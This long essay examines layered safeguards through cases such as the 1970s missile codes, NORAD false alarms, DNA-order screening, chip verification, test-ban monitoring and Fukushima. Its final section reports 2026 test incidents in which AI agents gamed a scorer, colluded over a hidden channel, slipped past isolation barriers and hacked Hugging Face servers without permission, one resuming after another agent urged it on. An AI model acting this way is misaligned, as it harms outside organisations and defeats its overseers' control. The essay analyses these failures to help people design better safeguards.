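People can also defeat a lock by giving everyone the key. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claims that until 1977 the code for the locks on America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

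Blair (2015) replied with quotations from Air Force documents. A 1973 manual required crews to keep the code wheels at eight zeros "under normal conditions". That proves little by itself, because the 1978 manual also gives a normal setting, which crews had to replace with a real code before a launch. His other evidence is stronger. The earlier launch checklist included a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes a plan to remove the code from the control centres, so that crews would have to receive it from outside.

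Blair was a party to the dispute and chose the quotations. If they are accurate, the crews already had whatever code the missiles needed, so its exact digits hardly matter. The crews still had to turn their launch keys, but the code would not have stopped an unauthorised launch.

Blair explains that the change came about because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and so had to let officers nap on duty. A sleeping officer could not watch a colleague, and a working code lock was meant to make up for this.

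### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Detectors raise a different problem, because a false alarm can itself be dangerous. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a mass missile attack because someone had fed test data into the live system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, a technician had loaded a training tape, but investigators could not reproduce how its contents reached the main warning centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of the "extreme danger" of such errors.

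Another false alarm followed at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, but later showed an attack by land-based missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command post received a warning of submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

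The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration until the error returned on 6 June and sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

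Within minutes on 3 June, officers at every command post had concluded that the warning was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the attack shown varied between command posts. Officers could check the warning against the satellites and radars because some of that data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

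Neither false alarm began in a sensor, so more satellites or radars would not have fixed either fault. A separate path for the data helped the officers. Stanislav Petrov similarly drew confidence from the lack of radar confirmation in 1983. More sensors can even increase the number of false alarms. Suppose that each of four independent sensors gives a false alarm on 1% of nights. If any one of them can raise an alert, false alerts will occur on 3.9% of nights. Requiring two to agree reduces this to about 0.06%, but an attack that only one sensor detects will then raise no alert.

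The most useful repairs were simple. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending to others. It also built a separate centre for testing software, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO later testified that the faulty chip cost 46 cents.

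Officials disagreed about the danger. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated, denied that the country had come close to starting a nuclear war, because people had caught the error and many more steps stood between starting engines and launching an attack. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both can be right, since a false alarm that frightens the other side is dangerous even if nobody launches anything. The senators also doubted whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that human safeguards would have to contain them.

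### Screening orders for DNA

The warning system watched for a few unmistakable events, but a company that sells DNA has to find rare dangerous orders among many ordinary ones. Laboratories often buy genes instead of making them, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point, because it turns a digital design into physical material. A careful supplier handles an order roughly as follows:

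1. The customer submits the sequence, along with their name, institution and purpose.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
3. Staff check that the institution is legitimate, that the customer is who they claim to be, and that the purpose is plausible.
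4. A trained reviewer examines any match above a set threshold and may ask the customer for more information.
5. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

The description of the second and third steps comes from *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a review of current practice. The two steps cover different risks. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a criminal may order something that resembles nothing in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats the customer check as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, but not as a substitute for checking the sequence.

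The software is good at recognising the dangerous sequences it already covers. The American standards agency, NIST, sent several developers a set of sequences without telling them which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of the whole set correctly. Most disagreements came from a single tool, often because its developers defined a dangerous sequence differently.

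Human reviewers are necessary because even a small error rate creates a lot of work. A company that received 100,000 harmless orders a year and wrongly flagged 3% of them would have 3,000 to investigate. Less specialised tools can have much higher error rates. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test in which an average of 34% of results from BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may begin to approve orders without much thought, as the crews at Minot did with their missiles.

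### Proteins that AI has redesigned

A database search relies on dangerous sequences resembling known ones. AI tools for protein design make this less reliable, because they can propose a protein with a different sequence that may still have the same function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well screening software detects such sequences.

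The researchers used such tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer, then ran the sequences through screening software. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The software had a good record with natural sequences, so ordinary tests had not revealed the weakness. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers then worked with four companies on a repair. The improved software caught 97% of the versions that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

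The 97% detection rate applies only to that group, not to every altered sequence. The danger posed by the missed sequences is also uncertain, because the researchers made none of the proteins, and a computer's prediction that an altered protein will work may be wrong. An attacker would also have to get past the customer check and turn the product into a weapon, although repeated attempts would increase the chance of success.

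A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the repaired tools on pieces of redesigned sequences. Two detected even short pieces reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. This is encouraging, but each repair responds to a method defenders already know about. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that a harmful design need not come from a known pathogen. To recognise such a design, software would have to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than comparing it with a list of known threats.

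The study depended on restraint as well as software. The companies had time to repair their tools before publication, and the researchers withheld sensitive data, which a non-profit organisation shares only with people who pass a review of their need for it. Publishing everything at once might have done more harm than good.

### Who has to screen

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, promise to check both the sequences ordered and the customers. They say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is high for a voluntary rule, but an attacker can look for a supplier among the other 20%. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

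In 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. It took effect in late April 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline.

The order provides for serious penalties, including a loss of federal funding for up to five years, but its requirement to buy from screened suppliers depends on the revised framework. Without that framework, researchers have no clear standard to meet. Even a completed framework would not cover purchases made with private money. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would close that gap by placing the duty on sellers.

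Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for suppliers in the EU. The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

A law requiring every DNA seller to screen orders would raise the share of orders screened and stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Inspectors could send test orders to check whether companies were screening as they claimed. But a national law would not cover suppliers abroad, and machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would need separate safeguards.

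### Verifying what AI chips do

Compliance with a limit on AI development might be easier to check in one respect, because advanced AI chips, like plutonium, are easier to track than bacteria. The chips do not reproduce, few companies can make them, and a large number of them in one place uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to verify where the chips are and what their owners use them for.

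Location is the simpler of the two to check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

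This only works if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer, since anyone with a copy could answer in the chip's place. Protecting a key from the hardware's owner is difficult. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that they could extract keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. They could then undermine the remote checks customers use to confirm that NVIDIA's AI chips are running securely.

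Verifying what a chip is used for is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

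However, the sample has to come from a complete list of chips. Inspectors would miss undeclared ones, as they missed Iraq's secret uranium work. Records of chip sales, electricity use and network traffic could help reveal a hidden data centre, but could not easily show whether a declared one was training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

Location checks are much closer to practical use than checks on training. NVIDIA had developed optional software for locating its chips by December 2025, whereas nobody has yet shown that checks on training would work across a large data centre whose owner wanted to defeat them. Distrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned NVIDIA over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and the company denied that there were any. A government that fears hidden controls is unlikely to welcome a device that reports to a foreign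 server, even if it accepts the limit being verified.

Current law requires much less than these proposals would allow. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Both laws rely mainly on what developers report, and neither requires chips to keep a record. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export. These checks could expose smuggling but not a forbidden training run. No treaty limits the computing power that a country may use for AI, so an international inspector would currently have no rule to verify.

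### Monitoring pathogens and cleaning the air

When the other safeguards fail, technology can still reduce the number of people who suffer, for example by detecting an epidemic earlier. In spring 2020, researchers at Yale measured coronavirus genetic material in sewage sludge from a treatment plant that served about 200,000 people around New Haven, Connecticut. Its level changed one to four days before hospital admissions did, and six to eight days before the change appeared in published test results.

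Most of that longer lead came from delays in reporting. When the researchers used the dates people took their tests, the sludge signal was at most two days ahead. When cases are doubling every three days, even a few days' warning could be valuable, but only if officials act on it. The researchers also knew which virus to look for. To catch a new pathogen, a laboratory would have to sequence everything in the sample and recognise something unfamiliar, which costs more and may work only after many people are infected.

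Indoor air can be cleaned without identifying the pathogen. At a hospital in Lima, researchers passed air from a tuberculosis ward to groups of guinea pigs for 535 days. One group breathed the ward's air only on days when ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling were on and fans were mixing the air. About 9.5% of this group caught tuberculosis, compared with 35% of the guinea pigs that breathed untreated air.

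The effect of ultraviolet lamps on infections in ordinary buildings is less certain. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure. Residents also meet in rooms without lamps and catch infections at close range, where the lamps have little time to disinfect the air.

The benefit of cleaner air also depends on how much of the pathogen people would otherwise inhale. In a standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is the dose a person inhales. Halving the dose cuts a 10% chance of infection to about 5%, but cuts a 90% chance only to about 68%. Against a very contagious pathogen, modestly better ventilation would therefore leave most exposed people infected, and protecting them would require much cleaner air.

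## How the components support and undermine one another

Researchers have designed ways to check what AI chips are doing, but no treaty sets a limit for inspectors to verify. For nuclear tests, governments built detection instruments, set up an organisation to run them and almost stopped testing. Each step made the others easier to sustain. Other combinations work less well because a new safeguard can weaken existing ones or fail for the same reason they do.

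### A test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to Kommersant.

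The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna without waiting for these countries. The commission now runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, and other instruments record sound waves in the sea and air or collect radioactive particles and gases.

An underground nuclear explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The explosion's compression waves are therefore strong compared with its surface waves. Computers in Vienna work out where and when the event happened from the waves' arrival times at different stations, and analysts then correct the results. Radioactive xenon leaking from the site can later show that the explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion produces none.

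The commission sends its data to all signatories and announces its main findings publicly, so a government that distrusts American intelligence can examine the evidence itself.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests:

| Date of test | Seismic magnitude | Xenon clearly linked to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | No |
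| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | No |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | No |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | No |

More than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, although its yield was below one kiloton and much of the monitoring network did not yet exist. In 2013, 94 stations recorded another North Korean test, and governments had the first estimates little more than an hour later, before North Korea announced the test.

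North Korea wanted the world to know about its nuclear tests, so detecting them does not show that the network would catch a state trying to hide a small one. In May 1998 India announced two tests of less than a kiloton that seismologists could not find in their data.

The norm against nuclear testing has held well. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times. India and Pakistan stopped after 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century.

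All four components contributed to the restraint on nuclear testing. Because most governments thought testing was wrong or dangerous, they were willing to pay for monitoring stations that no treaty in force obliged them to build. The stations made a secret test more likely to be detected, and the commission and its analysts made the evidence credible. But the main nuclear powers also had little to gain from testing. The United States had already carried out over a thousand tests and could study its weapons with computer simulations. It also had its own sensors, so nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the network run from Vienna.

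### The moratorium in late 2026

By late November 2026 no state had openly broken the moratorium on nuclear testing since North Korea's last test, but the norm was under heavy strain. President Trump had said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing to be on an equal footing with Russia and China. He accused both countries of testing in secret, which they deny.

Early in 2026, American officials alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), data from the test-ban treaty's monitoring network and from other civilian seismometers are inconclusive. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but no state can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force. This institutional gap also weakens the norm against testing, because an accusation nobody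 can check gives other states an excuse to test.

Better instruments might close part of the gap. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States imitated this with conventional explosives. *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi) places the experiment about 300 metres below the Nevada test site and adds that Washington has not made clear whether it will resume nuclear explosions.

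Resuming nuclear tests still has prominent supporters. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued in November that nobody knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear blast, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen the following day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

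### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire because an extra safeguard can increase risk through common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

"Common-mode error" is Sagan's term for a common-cause failure. His example, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes, is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the rest stop, but it can also start the fire. If each of n engines fails with chance p, and a share c of those failures destroys the whole aircraft, then

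chance of losing the aircraft = 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

Sagan sets c at 40%. If p is 10%, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. A third engine would make the aircraft safer only if c were below about 8%. In the beta-factor model, by contrast, the chance of a shared-cause failure stays the same however many layers there are, so an extra layer may not help but never makes things worse.

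An extra guard, like an extra engine, can add risk, because he might help the thieves. In their guide to insider threats, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Shirking means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. The crews at Minot who skipped their checks may have reasoned this way. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman suspects that shirking also contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had some switches installed upside down. He writes that more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. This is only a guess about the cause, since a smaller group might have missed the switches too.

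Shirking has to be severe to outweigh the benefit of another check. Suppose one inspector alone misses 10% of faults. Two inspectors who work independently will do worse only if each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. If they tend to miss the same faults, a smaller drop in effort is enough to make two inspectors worse than one. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical model, similarly finds that shirking can make a larger team less reliable, but that the team can stay as reliable if a small reduction in effort makes the work much less burdensome for each member.

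Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research that found more child poisonings after the law required safety caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles within reach. But later, in 2002, the economist Gregory Rodgers estimated that the caps had reduced aspirin deaths among young children by about a third.

Sagan's more striking case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after a cold night. Engineers had warned that the cold might stop a rubber seal in the booster from closing properly. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold affected both seals.

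This reading of the accident can be disputed. The official investigation stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. The explanations are compatible, since managers under pressure have more reason to let a backup reassure them.

People overcompensate for a safeguard only if they know about it and have something to gain from taking more risk. This cancels the safeguard's benefit only if they take enough extra risk. If a device halves the danger of each flight, its users would have to fly twice as often to face the same total danger as before.

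Norman adds that conscientious workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. More training may not help, because these workers are often the most motivated people in the organisation.

### Bunn's reply and a simulation

Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), accepts that guards are not like spare parts and adds to Sagan's list. Interviews suggested that some American plants had responded to the new security rules by making guards work longer hours, hiring hastily and holding down pay.

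But more guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might fight if there were enough of them to win. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous in a fight against three attackers, but would matter much less among 20.

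Bunn also showed how much Sagan's illustration of shirking depends on the assumed drop in effectiveness as guards are added. Sagan gave a lone guard a 75% chance of stopping an attack and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's chance for each additional guard. Bunn suggested multiplying each guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if their failures are independent.

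| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards results entirely from subtracting rather than multiplying. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because experienced managers all over the world employ large guard forces and do not seem to think them useless. He also admits that there are no public data on the shape of the real curve. He proposes collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers with weapons like those in laser tag try to break into a site.

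Ted Yellman, in a later issue of the same journal, also thought Sagan had made too much of the pitfalls. His *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) separates failures that spread from one component to another from those with a common external cause. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. For example, a firewall between two engines may stop a fire from spreading, but it doesn't protect them from a flock of birds that hits both.

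Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested all three of Sagan's hypotheses in a computer simulation and concluded that the results supported two, common-mode errors and shirking. In the conference version of the study, the simulated site starts with eight guards but needs the strength of ten, and its managers hire more whenever security seems too low.

When infiltrators could join the guards, security improved at first but fell again before reaching its target. The managers could properly supervise only ten guards, so each additional one made infiltration easier. They responded to the decline by hiring even more guards. Increasing the capacity to supervise guards along with their number solved the problem.

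Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, though it did not make the system backfire by itself. Under the simulation's assumptions, 10 guards do the work of 10, 12 do the work of 8.4, and 20 do the work of 11. The managers therefore reach their target if they can afford to keep hiring, but if they had to stop at 12, they would be worse off than with 10.

Managers who felt safe opened more risky facilities until security was only just adequate again, which left them exposed to any infiltration. This overcompensation did not make the system backfire either.

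A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how strong the effects are in real life. Ghaffarzadegan chose the figures for shirking and infiltration himself. Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed (CISAC, 2017). He had never recommended fewer guards, and the evidence does not support a general rule against adding them.

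### When a fine replaces a norm

There is better evidence that one kind of safeguard can displace another. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when they were late.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six of the centres then began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late pickups at these centres rose to almost twice their original level. The centres abolished the fine after 12 weeks, but late pickups stayed about as high for the remaining four weeks of the study. There was no such change at the other four centres, which never had a fine.

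Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers and then came to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Parents may also have feared an unknown punishment for being late, and learned from the fine that the worst the centre would do was charge them $3. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Suppose, in the terms used earlier for norms, that avoiding shame is worth 6 to a parent and avoiding the fine is worth 3. If the fine removes all the shame, the deterrent to being late falls from 6 to 3. If the fine is then abolished and the shame does not return, the deterrent falls to 0.

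The study covered ten centres in one city, and the fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee. A large enough fine would presumably have made parents punctual, whatever they felt about it. Small charges do not always undermine good behaviour. Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic bags in 2002, and their use fell by about 90%.

The experiment is most relevant to a laboratory or company that faces a small, predictable fine for something profitable. A firm that could earn $100 million by releasing a product a month early might treat a $1 million fine for skipping a safety test as an ordinary cost, and its staff might stop thinking of the test as a duty. The experiment is less relevant to states. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, it condemned the country's nuclear test in the same resolution, and nobody thought that enduring the sanctions made the test acceptable.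 Officials can therefore reduce the danger that a penalty will weaken the sense of duty by making penalties large and saying plainly that paying one does not make the conduct acceptable.

### Fukushima

The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was a common-cause failure. On 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started to power the cooling pumps. The pumps were still essential because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down.

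The tsunami arrived about 40 minutes later. The sea walls were designed for waves of up to 5.5 metres, according to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident. They held back the first wave, but the largest one reached 14 to 15 metres and flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and it served reactors 5 and 6, which had been shut down for maintenance.

Most of the generators stood in basements. A few were on higher ground and used air instead of seawater for cooling, which should have made them more independent. But some of these could not deliver power because water had flooded the electrical panels they were connected to. The flood also disabled many of the batteries. Operators had to work in the dark with few usable instruments, and the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

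The wave was an external cause, but the operator, TEPCO, had some warning of it. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study instead of raising the wall, and did not report the figure to the regulator until four days before the disaster.

In 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that in 1993 a government safety body had asked power companies to help explain why Japan did not need to prepare for a long blackout.

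The regulator's closeness to TEPCO made it a poor backup for the company. TEPCO and the officials who should have challenged it both wanted the reactors to keep running, and both thought a tsunami as large as the one that struck was too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing. When the tsunami disabled the equipment, the operators had no adequate procedures or training for losing all power.

A different regulator might still have accepted the low wall, since experts disagreed about the danger. The officials who accepted it also supervised the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Onagawa survived despite the weak regulator, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. This decision is often credited to one engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, who knew about a great tsunami in the year 869.

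### Shared causes to look for

Someone who reviews a mixed strategy can look for at least five conditions that might weaken several components at once:

- Competition can weaken government rules as well as companies' safety tests, because a country that regulates first may lose the industry to another.
- Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding faults and keeps staff from learning about failures elsewhere. It also hides breaches of a norm, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme.
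- Common funding lets one budget cut weaken everything it pays for. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that money problems threaten the monitoring of nuclear tests. The same governments pay for the stations, the data centre and the analysts.
- Common suppliers can put the same fault into safeguards that look different, like the packing in the two kinds of pump at Sequoyah. AI developers may likewise depend on the same outside firms to test their models.
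- Common assumptions are the hardest to notice because the people who share them rarely think to question them. The crews at Minot all believed that the missiles were harmless, and at Fukushima both the company and the regulator discounted a large tsunami.

The list comes from cases that ended badly, so it cannot show how often a shared condition does no harm. Removing a shared condition can also do harm. Secrecy, for example, protects the details of redesigned toxins that screening software might miss. Readers can use the list by taking two safeguards at a time and asking what single event, budget cut or mistaken belief would disable both.

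### A test for a new safeguard

Before adding a safeguard, an organisation should ask what the safeguard depends on, who will become less careful because of it, and what it replaces. Suppose a company selling DNA plans to buy a second screening program. If both programs search the same database of known pathogens, the second will miss most of what the first misses. Reviewers may stop looking closely at orders that both programs have passed. The company may also pay for the new software by cutting the staff who check customers.

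If a company adds a second screening program but cuts the staff who check customers, the cuts could cancel the benefit. In an invented example, the first program misses 10% of dangerous orders and the customer checks miss 30% of those, so 3% get through. A second program that catches half of what the first misses should reduce this to 1.5%. But if the remaining staff miss 60% instead of 30%, 3% get through again.

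More generally, let a be the fraction of the original risk that would remain if the new safeguard didn't affect the others, and b the factor by which it increases their failure rate. The new safeguard reduces risk only if a × b is less than 1. Here a is 0.5 and b is 2, so the company has paid for a safeguard that leaves the risk unchanged.

Nobody will know a and b exactly in advance, but the company can measure their combined effect by testing the whole process, much as Bunn proposed for guards. It could send itself disguised dangerous orders before and after the change and count how many get through. If more get through afterwards, it should rehire the checking staff before buying more software.

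## Frontier AI: what the four components did in the 2026 incidents

Testing an AI model can cause harm if the test does not contain the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest AI models could hack when some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also hacked real organisations during tests. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, but they show how safeguards on frontier AI work when something goes wrong.

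### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves, running programs and acting on the results). In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up.

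OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

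The agents were trying to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

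A few agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Another paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Dung and Mai list collusion between AI systems among their failure conditions, and here it also weakened the agents' own restraint.

### What gave way and who noticed

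OpenAI had several chances to stop the test before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
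| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and another alert followed | Staff took the service offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the attack on 20 July |

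The main technical safeguard was isolation. One barrier separated the agents from the internet and another separated them from each other, but both depended on the same internal service. Weaknesses in that service let agents get past both barriers, which were therefore only partly independent.

OpenAI had other technical safeguards but was not using them in this test. Its public products have filters and a program that reviews what a model is about to do, but OpenAI had left these off to measure the models' full abilities. It also used chain-of-thought monitoring, software that reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, on many training runs but not on these evaluations.

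OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. OpenAI produced both figures after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check them.

Training may have made matters worse. In one run that helped produce the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they should not have touched, and sometimes earned rewards for results they got this way. This was a latent condition in Reason's sense, because it made an attack more likely weeks before the test.

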